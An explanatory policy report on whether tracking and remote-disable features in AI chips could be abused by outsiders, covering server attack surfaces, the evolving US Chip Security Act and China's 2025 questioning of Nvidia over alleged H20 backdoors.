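# Could tracking and remote-disable features in AI chips be exploited by criminals or foreign states?

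## What chip governance features are, and who might attack them

Chip governance features are functions in an AI chip, or in the software that runs it, that let someone other than the chip's operator check or restrict its use. The simplest would report roughly where the chip is, and the strongest would let an authority switch it off remotely. Most of the debate concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), the large processors that the US company Nvidia and its rivals sell for training and running AI models. In 2025, Nvidia and the Chinese government both objected that such features would endanger the chips' users. Whether they are right depends on what the feature can do, how the server around it works, and who is attacking.

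### Export controls and smuggling

The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. BIS justifies them in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, on the grounds that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. The uses it lists include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

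AI chips still reach China despite export controls, through what is officially called diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, about why diversion is hard to stop. Most of these chips are made outside the United States, so US officers have few chances to intervene, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on computing policy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them on to China,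 after which the shell company disappears.

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. That number could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a statistical model from a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a similar median of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to about 1.09 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is ever discovered, for which Epoch AI's modellers considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

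BIS works from trade data, tips, intelligence and a limited number of visits to buyers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The proposals are meant to fill that gap. If a chip could prove where it was, investigators would know which shipments to look into. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 US bill, would require location verification for exported AI chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) concluded that the checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings had received too little attention.

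### How an AI server starts up and takes orders

Most of the security terms in this debate come up in the routine operation of a single server. Suppose a technician wants to start a server in a data centre several hundred kilometres away. It holds perhaps eight GPUs and two ordinary processors, none of which has power.

The technician first connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer inside the server. It has its own processor and software, and usually its own network connection, and it keeps running when the rest of the server is off. An administrator can use it to cut or restore power, watch the screen and load new low-level software. Large data centres could hardly function without it. An intruder who logs in to it as an administrator can do the same things without using any governance feature.

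When a GPU powers on, it loads its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the device. Malicious firmware would run underneath the operating system, where ordinary security tools have trouble detecting it, so the chip checks the firmware before running it. The chipmaker uses a secret number, the signing key, to compute a signature for each firmware file. The chip holds a matching public number, which it can use to confirm signatures but not to produce them. If the signature is wrong, the chip does not run the file. Engineers call this secure boot, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes it as an existing feature of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

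A customer who rents the server may also want proof that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its software, which attestation provides. The customer's computer sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU combines that number with a digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs the result with a private key unique to that chip. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer. Ansari notes that the manufacturer fuses the H100's underlying keys into the silicon.

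Some months later, Nvidia releases a firmware update. The technician sends it to the whole fleet, often through the management controllers, and every chip checks the signature again.

A thief who extracts one chip's private key can impersonate that chip, but one who obtains the maker's signing key can write firmware that every chip trusting the key will accept, provided the thief can also get the firmware onto the machines.

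A system's attack surface is all the points where someone can try to enter, command or mislead it. These include the management controller, the update process and the attestation service, which all exist before anyone adds a governance feature. A backdoor is a way into a device that bypasses its normal access controls, usually without the operator's knowledge. A documented tracking function would not fit that definition, but the distinction may not matter much to a user whose chips stop working because a stranger has taken the function over.

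### Reporting, refusing and stopping

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by whether a regulator would use them for monitoring, verification or enforcement. Sorting them by what they can make a chip do is more useful for analyzing attacks.

The weakest kind of feature only reports information. Location verification is an example, provided the result doesn't automatically trigger anything else. In the most widely supported version, a trusted server at a known place (a landmark server) sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. An outsider who read these reports would learn roughly where chips are, and one who interfered with them could make an honest operator look dishonest, possibly without much skill. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that slow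 replies leave a chip's position uncertain, and that regulators could respond by assuming the worst. Anyone able to delay the traffic could then create suspicion without breaking any encryption. But the reports alone would not let an outsider halt the chip or read the data on it.

A second kind of feature stops the chip from running under set conditions. Geofencing, for example, stops a chip from working outside an approved area. Another example is offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until a new licence arrives. Ansari cites a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance. An outsider could cause an outage without forging anything, by blocking new licences or the location checks that the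 chip needs until the current allowance runs out.

The most powerful kind of feature is remote disable, or a kill switch, which lets someone other than the operator halt or degrade a chip by sending it a command. An outsider who could issue valid commands could choose when to stop every chip that accepts them.

However, more powerful features are not always more exposed to attack. To misuse a kill switch, an attacker would have to forge a stop command, which normally requires a stolen key or a flaw in the signature check. Under a licensing scheme, an attacker can do harm by blocking genuine licence messages, which is usually easier than forging signatures. So attackers who could not misuse a kill switch may still be able to disrupt a licensing scheme, though its users would have more warning. The amount of warning depends on how long each licence lasts.

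A feature can also move from one of the three categories to another after the chip has left the factory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an extra processor beside the AI chip that could either verify the chip's location or restrict it, depending on the firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a licensing system that works only as a reporting feature, because the checking party can see what happens but has no veto. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a firmware update might add operating licences to chips already in use. Someone who could sign firmware might therefore turn a reporting feature into one that stops the chip. They could also disable a chip with no governance feature by sending it firmware that does not work.

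As of April 2026, Ansari rated software-based location checks as achievable in the near term. Ansari rated hardware off-switches and remote disablement as still needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

### Who the attacker is

Most engineering work on these features concerns operators who want to evade them. O'Gara and colleagues explain that this is unusual because chip security has mostly protected users from thieves and spies, whereas designers of governance features have to treat the user as a possible attacker, one with physical access to the chip and unlimited time. Ansari divides such adversaries into commercial firms avoiding costs or paperwork, well-funded groups outside government, and states with specialised chip laboratories. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari considers it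 more dangerous for a state to insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, since every chip in the production run would carry it.

The authority or the maker may also misuse a feature. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), an early objection from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, warned that users at home and abroad would worry about the US government unilaterally shutting down their computing clusters. China has made the same kind of complaint. Stronger encryption would not prevent such misuse, because the authority already holds the key. Splitting control might help. Ansari describes proposals that would require several governments to agree before a chip could be disabled, but nobody has yet worked out such an arrangement in detail.

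The third party is anyone other than the operator, the maker and the authority that the feature is meant to serve, such as a ransomware gang or the intelligence service of an uninvolved country. This actor matters most to the question of exploitation by criminals and foreign states. A third party normally attacks over the network without touching the chip, so a tamper-resistant casing offers little protection. Security depends much more on who can reach the servers that issue commands and how well the maker guards its keys.

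A smuggler wants to disable a chip's governance feature or make it give false results, while an outside saboteur wants to keep it working and take control of it. The same flaw can help both. Anyone who copies a chip's private key can answer a location check from where the chip is supposed to be, which would hide smuggling, or from a forbidden place, which would make a compliant chip appear smuggled.

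Protection against evaders may also give outsiders a way to attack. O'Gara and colleagues list ways for a chip to respond when it detects tampering, including erasing its keys, blowing internal fuses and igniting a thin reactive layer that destroys the silicon. They worry about false alarms, which could disrupt work across a cluster of thousands of chips even if they were rare on each one. An outsider who learned to trigger the alarm remotely would have an unintended kill switch, and some of its effects would be permanent.

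Insiders do not fit neatly into these categories, because a company's employees do not always act for the company. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The charges concern 130 servers and have nothing to do with signing keys, but a third party could bribe or coerce an employee to get a key without breaking in.

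### The harms to look for

Most of the harms described below can already happen to an AI server without any governance feature, for example through its management controller. A feature should be judged by the harm it adds, whether by giving attackers a new way in, widening their reach, or making an attack easier. Five harms are worth testing for in each case.

- **Outage.** Chips stop or slow down. The damage depends on how many chips obey the same key and on whether anyone can undo it. An operator can load a new licence, but cannot repair a blown fuse.
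- **Extortion.** An attacker demands payment to end an outage, or to refrain from causing one. This takes more control than sabotage does, since victims have little reason to pay someone who cannot restore service or who has only one shot.
- **Spying.** An attacker reads models, data or details of what the chips are doing. A timed location reply contains none of this. Features that measure workloads do send out information about them, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that sharing such data with a government agency could make leaks more likely. They consider military and government users especially sensitive.
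- **Exposure of where chips are.** A list of locations would interest thieves, saboteurs and military planners. CSET recommends that a single body take responsibility for knowing where each chip should be, which would help enforcement and would also put the whole list within reach of one successful break-in.
- **False accusations of diversion.** Forged or disrupted reports make it seem that an honest operator's chips have moved. Suspicion can already rest on incomplete records. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs while Nvidia's own count found about 86,000 at its sites, yet Epoch AI's model leaves open the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. A false location report could add to such a case, and an operator that loses it may lose access to US chips altogether.

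## The Chip Security Act: what it would require and what it rules out

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to China or another forbidden destination. It was not yet law in mid-November 2026, and its text has changed a lot since May 2025. The first version could have led to chips that can be disabled remotely. The latest version has a clause about kill switches that supporters can cite, but it is weaker than it first looks.

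### Where the bill stands

Bill Huizenga (a Michigan Republican), Bill Foster (an Illinois Democrat) and colleagues introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on 15 May 2025 as H.R. 3447. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate bill, S. 1705. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, lists cosponsors as politically far apart as Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley. It describes reporting duties and chip records much like those in the House bill.

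The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the official action line reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote. It linked the bill's new urgency to the indictment, a week earlier, of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

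Since then the sponsors have tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which nearly always passes. Huizenga had already drafted an amendment for the fiscal 2026 NDAA in August 2025, and he wrote another for the fiscal 2027 bill in June 2026. In July *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website, cited several unnamed sources as saying that the Chip Security Act would be in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together for the floor. By late August *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) described the bill as part of the Senate's version, and three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep it in the final one.

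That was probably premature, because the bill's place in the NDAA and its exact wording were both still undecided in mid-November. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared an NDAA that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared a Senate committee. On 13 November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) still listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate text. Five days later, Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

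### How the text changed

The table compares the sponsor's copy of the original bill (Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) with the August 2025 draft (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025) and the 28 June 2026 version (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
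| What a check must do | Implement location verification | Permit location verification | Reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern |
| Examples of accepted checks | None given | Audits, company certifications, pings, other methods Commerce approves | Much the same |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Same | A check that fails to rule out diversion, if Commerce adopts such a rule |
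| Further mechanisms to study | Tamper prevention, workload checks, ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, other methods | Tamper prevention, other methods | Tamper prevention, other methods |
| Must Commerce then require them? | Yes, if it finds them appropriate | Yes, if it identifies any | No, but it may |
| Kill-switch clause | No | Yes | Yes |

All three versions define covered chips using Commerce's existing export categories, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. The later texts are narrower. The June 2026 amendment applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes ordinary processors and chips whose main function is routing network traffic. It also exempts any chip inside the United States.

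The row on further mechanisms shows why the original bill worried chipmakers. Commerce would have had a year to study measures including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Slowing a smuggled chip down or shutting it off would fit that description. If Commerce found such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it on every exported chip within two more years. The department could also have added mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it thought appropriate. Critics who said the May 2025 bill could lead to a kill switch were therefore right, although the bill did not order one.

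By August 2025, the study list no longer included workload checks (ways to confirm what a chip is computing) or changes to how chips function. That draft kept the foreign policy objective, but the June 2026 amendment does not include it.

### What would count as a check

An exporter might be able to comply without adding any function to its chips. The examples of accepted checks first appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July. They differ greatly in what an attacker could gain from them.

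The first is a periodic audit or inventory, in which someone visits the site where the chips are supposed to be and counts them. This gives attackers no new way into the chips over a network, though the inventory itself could leak.

Another option is a periodic statement by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for. The company has to show that it keeps continuous and secure control of them. The June 2026 amendment extends this requirement to repair and disposal, and lets Commerce accept statements from other companies it considers reliable. The option clearly suits a US cloud provider that runs its own data centre abroad, since it already has to know where its hardware is. The bill calls these statements attestations, but they are promises by a company and are unrelated to the cryptographic attestation that a chip performs.

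Only the third example, ping-based location verification through a landmark server, needs software or firmware that answers outside requests. It is therefore the only one that adds to a server's attack surface, by an amount that depends on the design. Commerce may also accept other methods, or combinations of methods, that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted.

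Commerce, however, makes the choice, so the exporter may not get the option it prefers. The June 2026 amendment lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies according to the risk of diversion. Commerce could accept a signed statement from a large US company in Japan but require pings from a little-known reseller in Malaysia. The security risk of pings would then fall mostly on the operators Commerce trusts least, including some honest ones.

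For the first round of requirements, Commerce may also use only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, and it may not read the bill as an instruction to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Together, these limits push any ping system towards software and firmware updates for existing designs. That avoids the cost of new silicon, but the security of the check then depends on the update process and the keys already in the chip.

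### When a missing answer becomes a report

The reporting rule has changed in a way that affects the risk of false accusations. Under the May 2025 bill, a company with an export licence had to tell Commerce promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. If the chips stopped responding because the network failed for a day, the company would have had nothing to report, since it would have had no such information.

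The committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes at length, would instead require Commerce to write a rule mandating a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A check that gets no response could therefore trigger a report.

An outsider who delays or blocks network traffic could trigger a mandatory report about chips that haven't moved. Suppose a data centre in Singapore has to pass a ping check every week, and somebody floods its network connection at the right times or slows its traffic to the landmark server. The check then can't confirm that the chips are where they should be. If this went on for long enough, the operator or its supplier would have to report them as unconfirmed. The failed checks would not prove diversion, and investigators could still go and look.

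The rule has to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the checking mechanism, so a brief outage should not trigger a report. Commerce would decide how long is reasonable. Under the June 2026 amendment, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, whereas the committee's version required one. The amendment also leaves open who would have to report, and asks Commerce to take public comments on that and on how companies should share the information securely. But breaking any of these rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most US export controls, so companies would have good reason to report too much.

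### What the kill-switch clause does

The clause was in the House draft by 15 July 2025, about two weeks before China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over the H20 chip and three weeks before Nvidia published its "No Backdoors" statement. It can't have been a response to either, though industry had presumably made the same points in private.

Under the clause in the June 2026 amendment, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of the chip. Kill switches and geofencing are only examples. An offline licence that slows a chip when the licence expires would surely hinder its functionality too.

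The word "meaningfully" is new. The July and August 2025 drafts covered any mechanism that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity, but Commerce could now argue that a small added risk doesn't count. Some change like this may have been unavoidable, because any function that answers requests over a network adds at least a little risk, and an opponent could have argued that the older wording ruled out pings altogether. But the amendment does not define "meaningfully" or specify who decides.

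More important, the clause does not forbid Commerce from requiring kill switches. A ban would read "Commerce may not require a kill switch". This clause is a rule of construction, an instruction on how to read the rest of the section, and it means only that the section cannot be read as ordering Commerce to require one. Commerce could still try to require one in two ways.

One is the bill's second stage. Within two years of enactment, and then every year for three years, Commerce must study possible improvements to the checks, including any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. It may then require the improvements it finds appropriate. A function that stops a stolen chip from running would prevent unauthorised use. A chipmaker would reply that Congress named kill switches in order to exclude them. That seems to me the more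 natural reading of what the lawmakers wanted, but the wording could also allow Commerce to require them. The chipmaker might also have trouble getting a court to hear its argument, because the amendment applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from much of the ordinary judicial review of agency action.

The other way is to ignore the bill. The same list of rules preserves any enforcement authority Commerce has under other laws, and the department regularly writes export rules without waiting for Congress. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule on AI chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. If Commerce wanted to require a remote-disable function for some export licences, this clause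 would not obviously stop it.

The clause also does not affect what chipmakers do voluntarily. But it still has some effect. The May 2025 bill told Commerce to study ways of modifying chips and to require the appropriate ones, and the current text does neither. If the department wanted kill switches, it would have to choose them itself, justify that choice despite the evident wishes of the bill's sponsors, and find a design that works. Ansari's review suggests that no such design exists yet.

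### Who protects the checking system

Neither the 2025 texts nor the June 2026 amendment sets a technical security standard for the checking system. They do not specify how a landmark server should store its keys, who should test the software before it goes onto customers' machines, or whom to notify after a break-in. Commerce could put all of this in its regulations, but Congress would not require it to.

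The June 2026 amendment requires Commerce to consult experts in cybersecurity and privacy, and to use their comments to keep the mechanisms in line with best practices. When Commerce develops the later improvements, it must also "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk". This is stronger than the same provision in the May 2025 bill, which mentioned only confidentiality. However, the duty to prioritize these risks applies only to the later improvements, not to the checks that come first.

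The timing of the security study is odd for the same reason. Commerce has two years from enactment to analyse whether the improvements could introduce new vulnerabilities into the chips, and how easily someone could tamper with them, but the first checks are due after one year. An earlier report, due after 210 days, must cover costs and feasibility. The amendment does not explicitly require it to cover new vulnerabilities, although a sensible official would look for them anyway. If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters could be running the first checks from December 2027, a year before Commerce had to publish an analysis of this kind.

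If someone then found a serious flaw, the amendment's waiver would be a clumsy response. To suspend the requirements, Commerce would have to find that they burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis. Commerce could presumably amend its own regulation faster, or switch the affected companies to audits.

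The location data could also be stolen. Every version, including the committee's, allows Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. The drafters do not seem to have settled at first what this meant, since the August 2025 draft still contains the bracketed query "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June 2026 amendment lets Commerce demand information for the record from almost anyone who handles a chip, including its designer, distributor and physical security providers. That information can include essential details of the checking mechanisms. A thief who copied the record might learn where the chips are and something about how the checks on them work.

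The amendment extends the confidentiality provision of the Export Control Reform Act, section 1761(h), to the new programme. This limits what the government may release to the public, for example in response to a freedom-of-information request, but it would not protect the record from a foreign intelligence service. Rehman, who wants stricter controls on AI, would make the record compulsory because it could help to verify a future treaty. Each chip added would make the record more valuable and its loss more damaging.

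### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. Its main complaint, as Newsroom America quotes it, was that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The last of these objections is the weakest. Audits and inventories are not new, every version of the bill limits the first checks to feasible techniques, and Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the measures. The "untested" objection is stronger and more relevant to security, because software that has never run across hundreds of thousands of chips in other people's data centres will probably have undiscovered bugs. The bill provides for consulting experts, but requiring independent testing before deployment would address the problem more directly.

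Other opponents worry about the industry's competitiveness. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers to leave out the chip measures to avoid harming US chip companies. The waiver and a yearly review of foreign competitors look like concessions to this view.

Supporters mostly talk about smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, on the need for confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. *Action Alert* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, urged committee members to vote for the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. In June the group publicised a coalition letter asking Congress to put location verification into the NDAA. Companies that sell tracking technology also endorsed the bill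 that month. They would profit from the bill, so their assurances that tracking is safe deserve as much suspicion as Nvidia's warnings that it is unsafe.

Supporters respond to concerns about kill switches by pointing to the bill's text, which calls for checking where a chip is but not for switching it off. This fairly answers the claim that the bill mandates a kill switch. It doesn't address the worry that a later administration might want one, or the question of whether outsiders could misuse the location checks.

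Huizenga also argues, in The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, that the bill directly supports President Trump's AI Action Plan. The July 2025 plan recommended that agencies explore using location verification features to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern, which falls well short of requiring those features on every exported chip. According to the July 2026 item on Senator Banks' site, the administration had not publicly taken a position on the bill.

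Some critics think the bill requires too little. Rehman points out that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so a company could remove anything incriminating from the site before the auditors came. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, because improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. The delay has one security advantage, since it leaves time to test the improvements. Weak audits are harder to defend, because if they miss too many smuggled chips, Commerce will have a reason to rely on pings instead.

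## China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. The CAC does not appear to have published any evidence that the H20 contains one. It had better grounds to worry that US law might later make Nvidia add tracking or shutdown functions.

### A chip that had just come back on sale

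Nvidia developed the H20 for Chinese customers after Washington tightened its export limits in 2023. The chip is a version of Nvidia's H100, slowed down to comply with those limits. The Trump administration restricted it anyway in April 2025. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

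In July the administration reversed its decision, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the change in Beijing. The summons came about two weeks after the reversal. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reported that Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* cited a Reuters report from the same week that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC, its Taiwanese manufacturer.

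Chinese firms wanted the H20 even though it was not especially fast. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power. Wang thought firms kept using the H20 only for its higher bandwidth and for CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that most AI developers use to write their programs.

### What the regulator alleged

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes a translation of the CAC's statement. The regulator claimed that serious security issues in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in H20s sold to China,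 and to submit supporting materials.

The CAC did not name the experts or describe a test, an incident or a faulty component. It also never stated outright that the H20 has a backdoor, although some coverage gave that impression. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), for instance, reported that the CAC had asserted a backdoor vulnerability because of tracking and shutdown technologies built into the chip. In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier relayed the accusation without adding evidence.

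The regulator probably had in mind remarks like those Reuters reported in early May in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Bill Foster, who later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's products already contained much of it. Independent technical experts agreed. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. That would be more complex to build, and he spoke only of beginning discussions about it.

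The CAC was roughly right to call tracking mature, if "mature" means that the necessary parts exist. Nvidia publicly maintained at the time that it could not track chips after selling them, and nobody was using the technique widely. The CAC had much less basis for calling remote shutdown mature, since Ansari's review still rated it as needing research and development nine months later.

### What a summons means in Chinese law

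The CAC cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs points to one article in each (56, 44 and 64, respectively) that lets officials call in a company and require it to fix a significant security risk they have discovered. Because a risk is enough, the CAC did not have to show that a backdoor existed or that anyone had used one.

Such a summons does not normally count as a penalty. A company that refuses to fix a known flaw can be fined, but the maximum is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review was the greater threat. The CAC opened one into Micron, a US maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of dealing with it. Nvidia was not under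 such a review when it was summoned, though Geopolitechs thought one likely if Washington kept pushing for location checks and Nvidia failed to convince the CAC.

### How state media took it up

The day after the summons, a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on Nvidia to produce "convincing security proofs", Reuters reported in *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The commentary went out on a *People's Daily* WeChat account under the name of Meng Fanzhe, who also appeared in a video version. China Media Project, a research group, pointed out that it never ran in the printed paper. The group's director, David Bandurski, called the commentary an "attack-dog tactic" rather than a formal statement of the leadership's views, though many news outlets treated it as a warning from the top of the party.

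A fuller technical argument came on 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) described as affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuantiantan's *Yuyuan Tan* (2025), a machine translation of the article, sets out several ways in which someone could track or disable an H20:

- **A hidden circuit in the power module.** It would cut the chip's power, or push the voltage to an unstable level, after a set running time or at a certain temperature or voltage. The example given is a chip that shuts itself off after 500 hours.
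- **A check in the boot firmware.** The chip would refuse to start, or would run with reduced performance, unless its location or authorisation met the conditions.
- **An instruction in a CUDA or driver update.** On a machine with an internet connection, this could also report the chip's location, collect files or record keystrokes.

An expert at Qianxin, a Chinese security company, told the account that adding a hardware backdoor during production was fairly easy but expensive, and that software, alone or combined with hardware, would be more flexible.

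All of this is technically plausible, but Yuyuantiantan did not report that anyone had taken an H20 apart, examined its firmware or found it sending suspicious messages. The 500-hour example would also be easy to test, though a rarer trigger could stay hidden much longer. Five hundred hours is about three weeks of continuous use, and Chinese firms had been buying H20s before the April restrictions, so a limit that short would already have stopped chips in their data centres.

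The article's best evidence was a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS had written that leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, already have many of the functions that on-chip governance would need. These functions include secure boot and attestation, which also protect a chip's owner from malware. They make a licence or location check easier to build, but their presence doesn't mean that Nvidia has built one.

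Yuyuantiantan also complained that the H20 was slow and wasted electricity. It put the chip's efficiency at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, against a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5. These complaints have no bearing on whether the chip is secure, and they make the article read more like a case against buying American.

### Advice to Chinese buyers

Officials were also making the same case in private. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that over several weeks they sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20. The guidance most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private companies from using the chip for government or national security work.

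Bloomberg reported that the notices discouraged purchases but did not ban them. They complicated Nvidia's return to the market, but it is hard to say how many sales Nvidia lost because of the security allegations, since Beijing was also pushing firms towards domestic chips for other reasons. A year later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described homemade chips as cornering the Chinese market.

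### Does the H20 contain a backdoor?

No authority or independent researcher appears to have published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Such evidence might include a trigger that other laboratories could reproduce, firmware that accepts undocumented commands, or images of a circuit with no legitimate purpose.

The lack of public evidence doesn't settle whether the H20 has a backdoor. A few hidden components are hard to find among billions of transistors, and the CAC could have kept a discovery secret. But China has capable chip laboratories and plenty of H20s to examine, and a proven backdoor would have damaged Nvidia's business worldwide. Even the experts quoted in the state press were careful. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a reprinted *China Daily* article, Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, predicted that backdoors would be Nvidia's "self-dug grave"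 if they proved real. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, considered tracking functions technically viable but did not claim that the H20 had them.

There is also little evidence that the chip has no tracking or remote-disable features. Nvidia denied the allegation at once and published a longer reply on 5 August, but it would have denied the allegation whether or not it was true. Notebookcheck reported, without giving a source, that the H20 has no hardware tracking module. Even if this is true, it would not rule out tracking, because a timed location check can run on functions the chip already has.

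The claim that the H20 has a backdoor is therefore unproven, and the public evidence gives little reason to believe it.

### Could US law require one later?

This claim was much better founded. The Chip Security Act, as it stood in July 2025, would have required location verification and a Commerce Department study of ways to modify the functionality of smuggled chips. A Chinese official who read the bill alongside Foster's remarks about booting could reasonably conclude that some members of Congress wanted a way to stop Nvidia chips from working in China. Yuyuantiantan's claim that the bill required "backdoors" was an overstatement, because the location checks would have been public knowledge.

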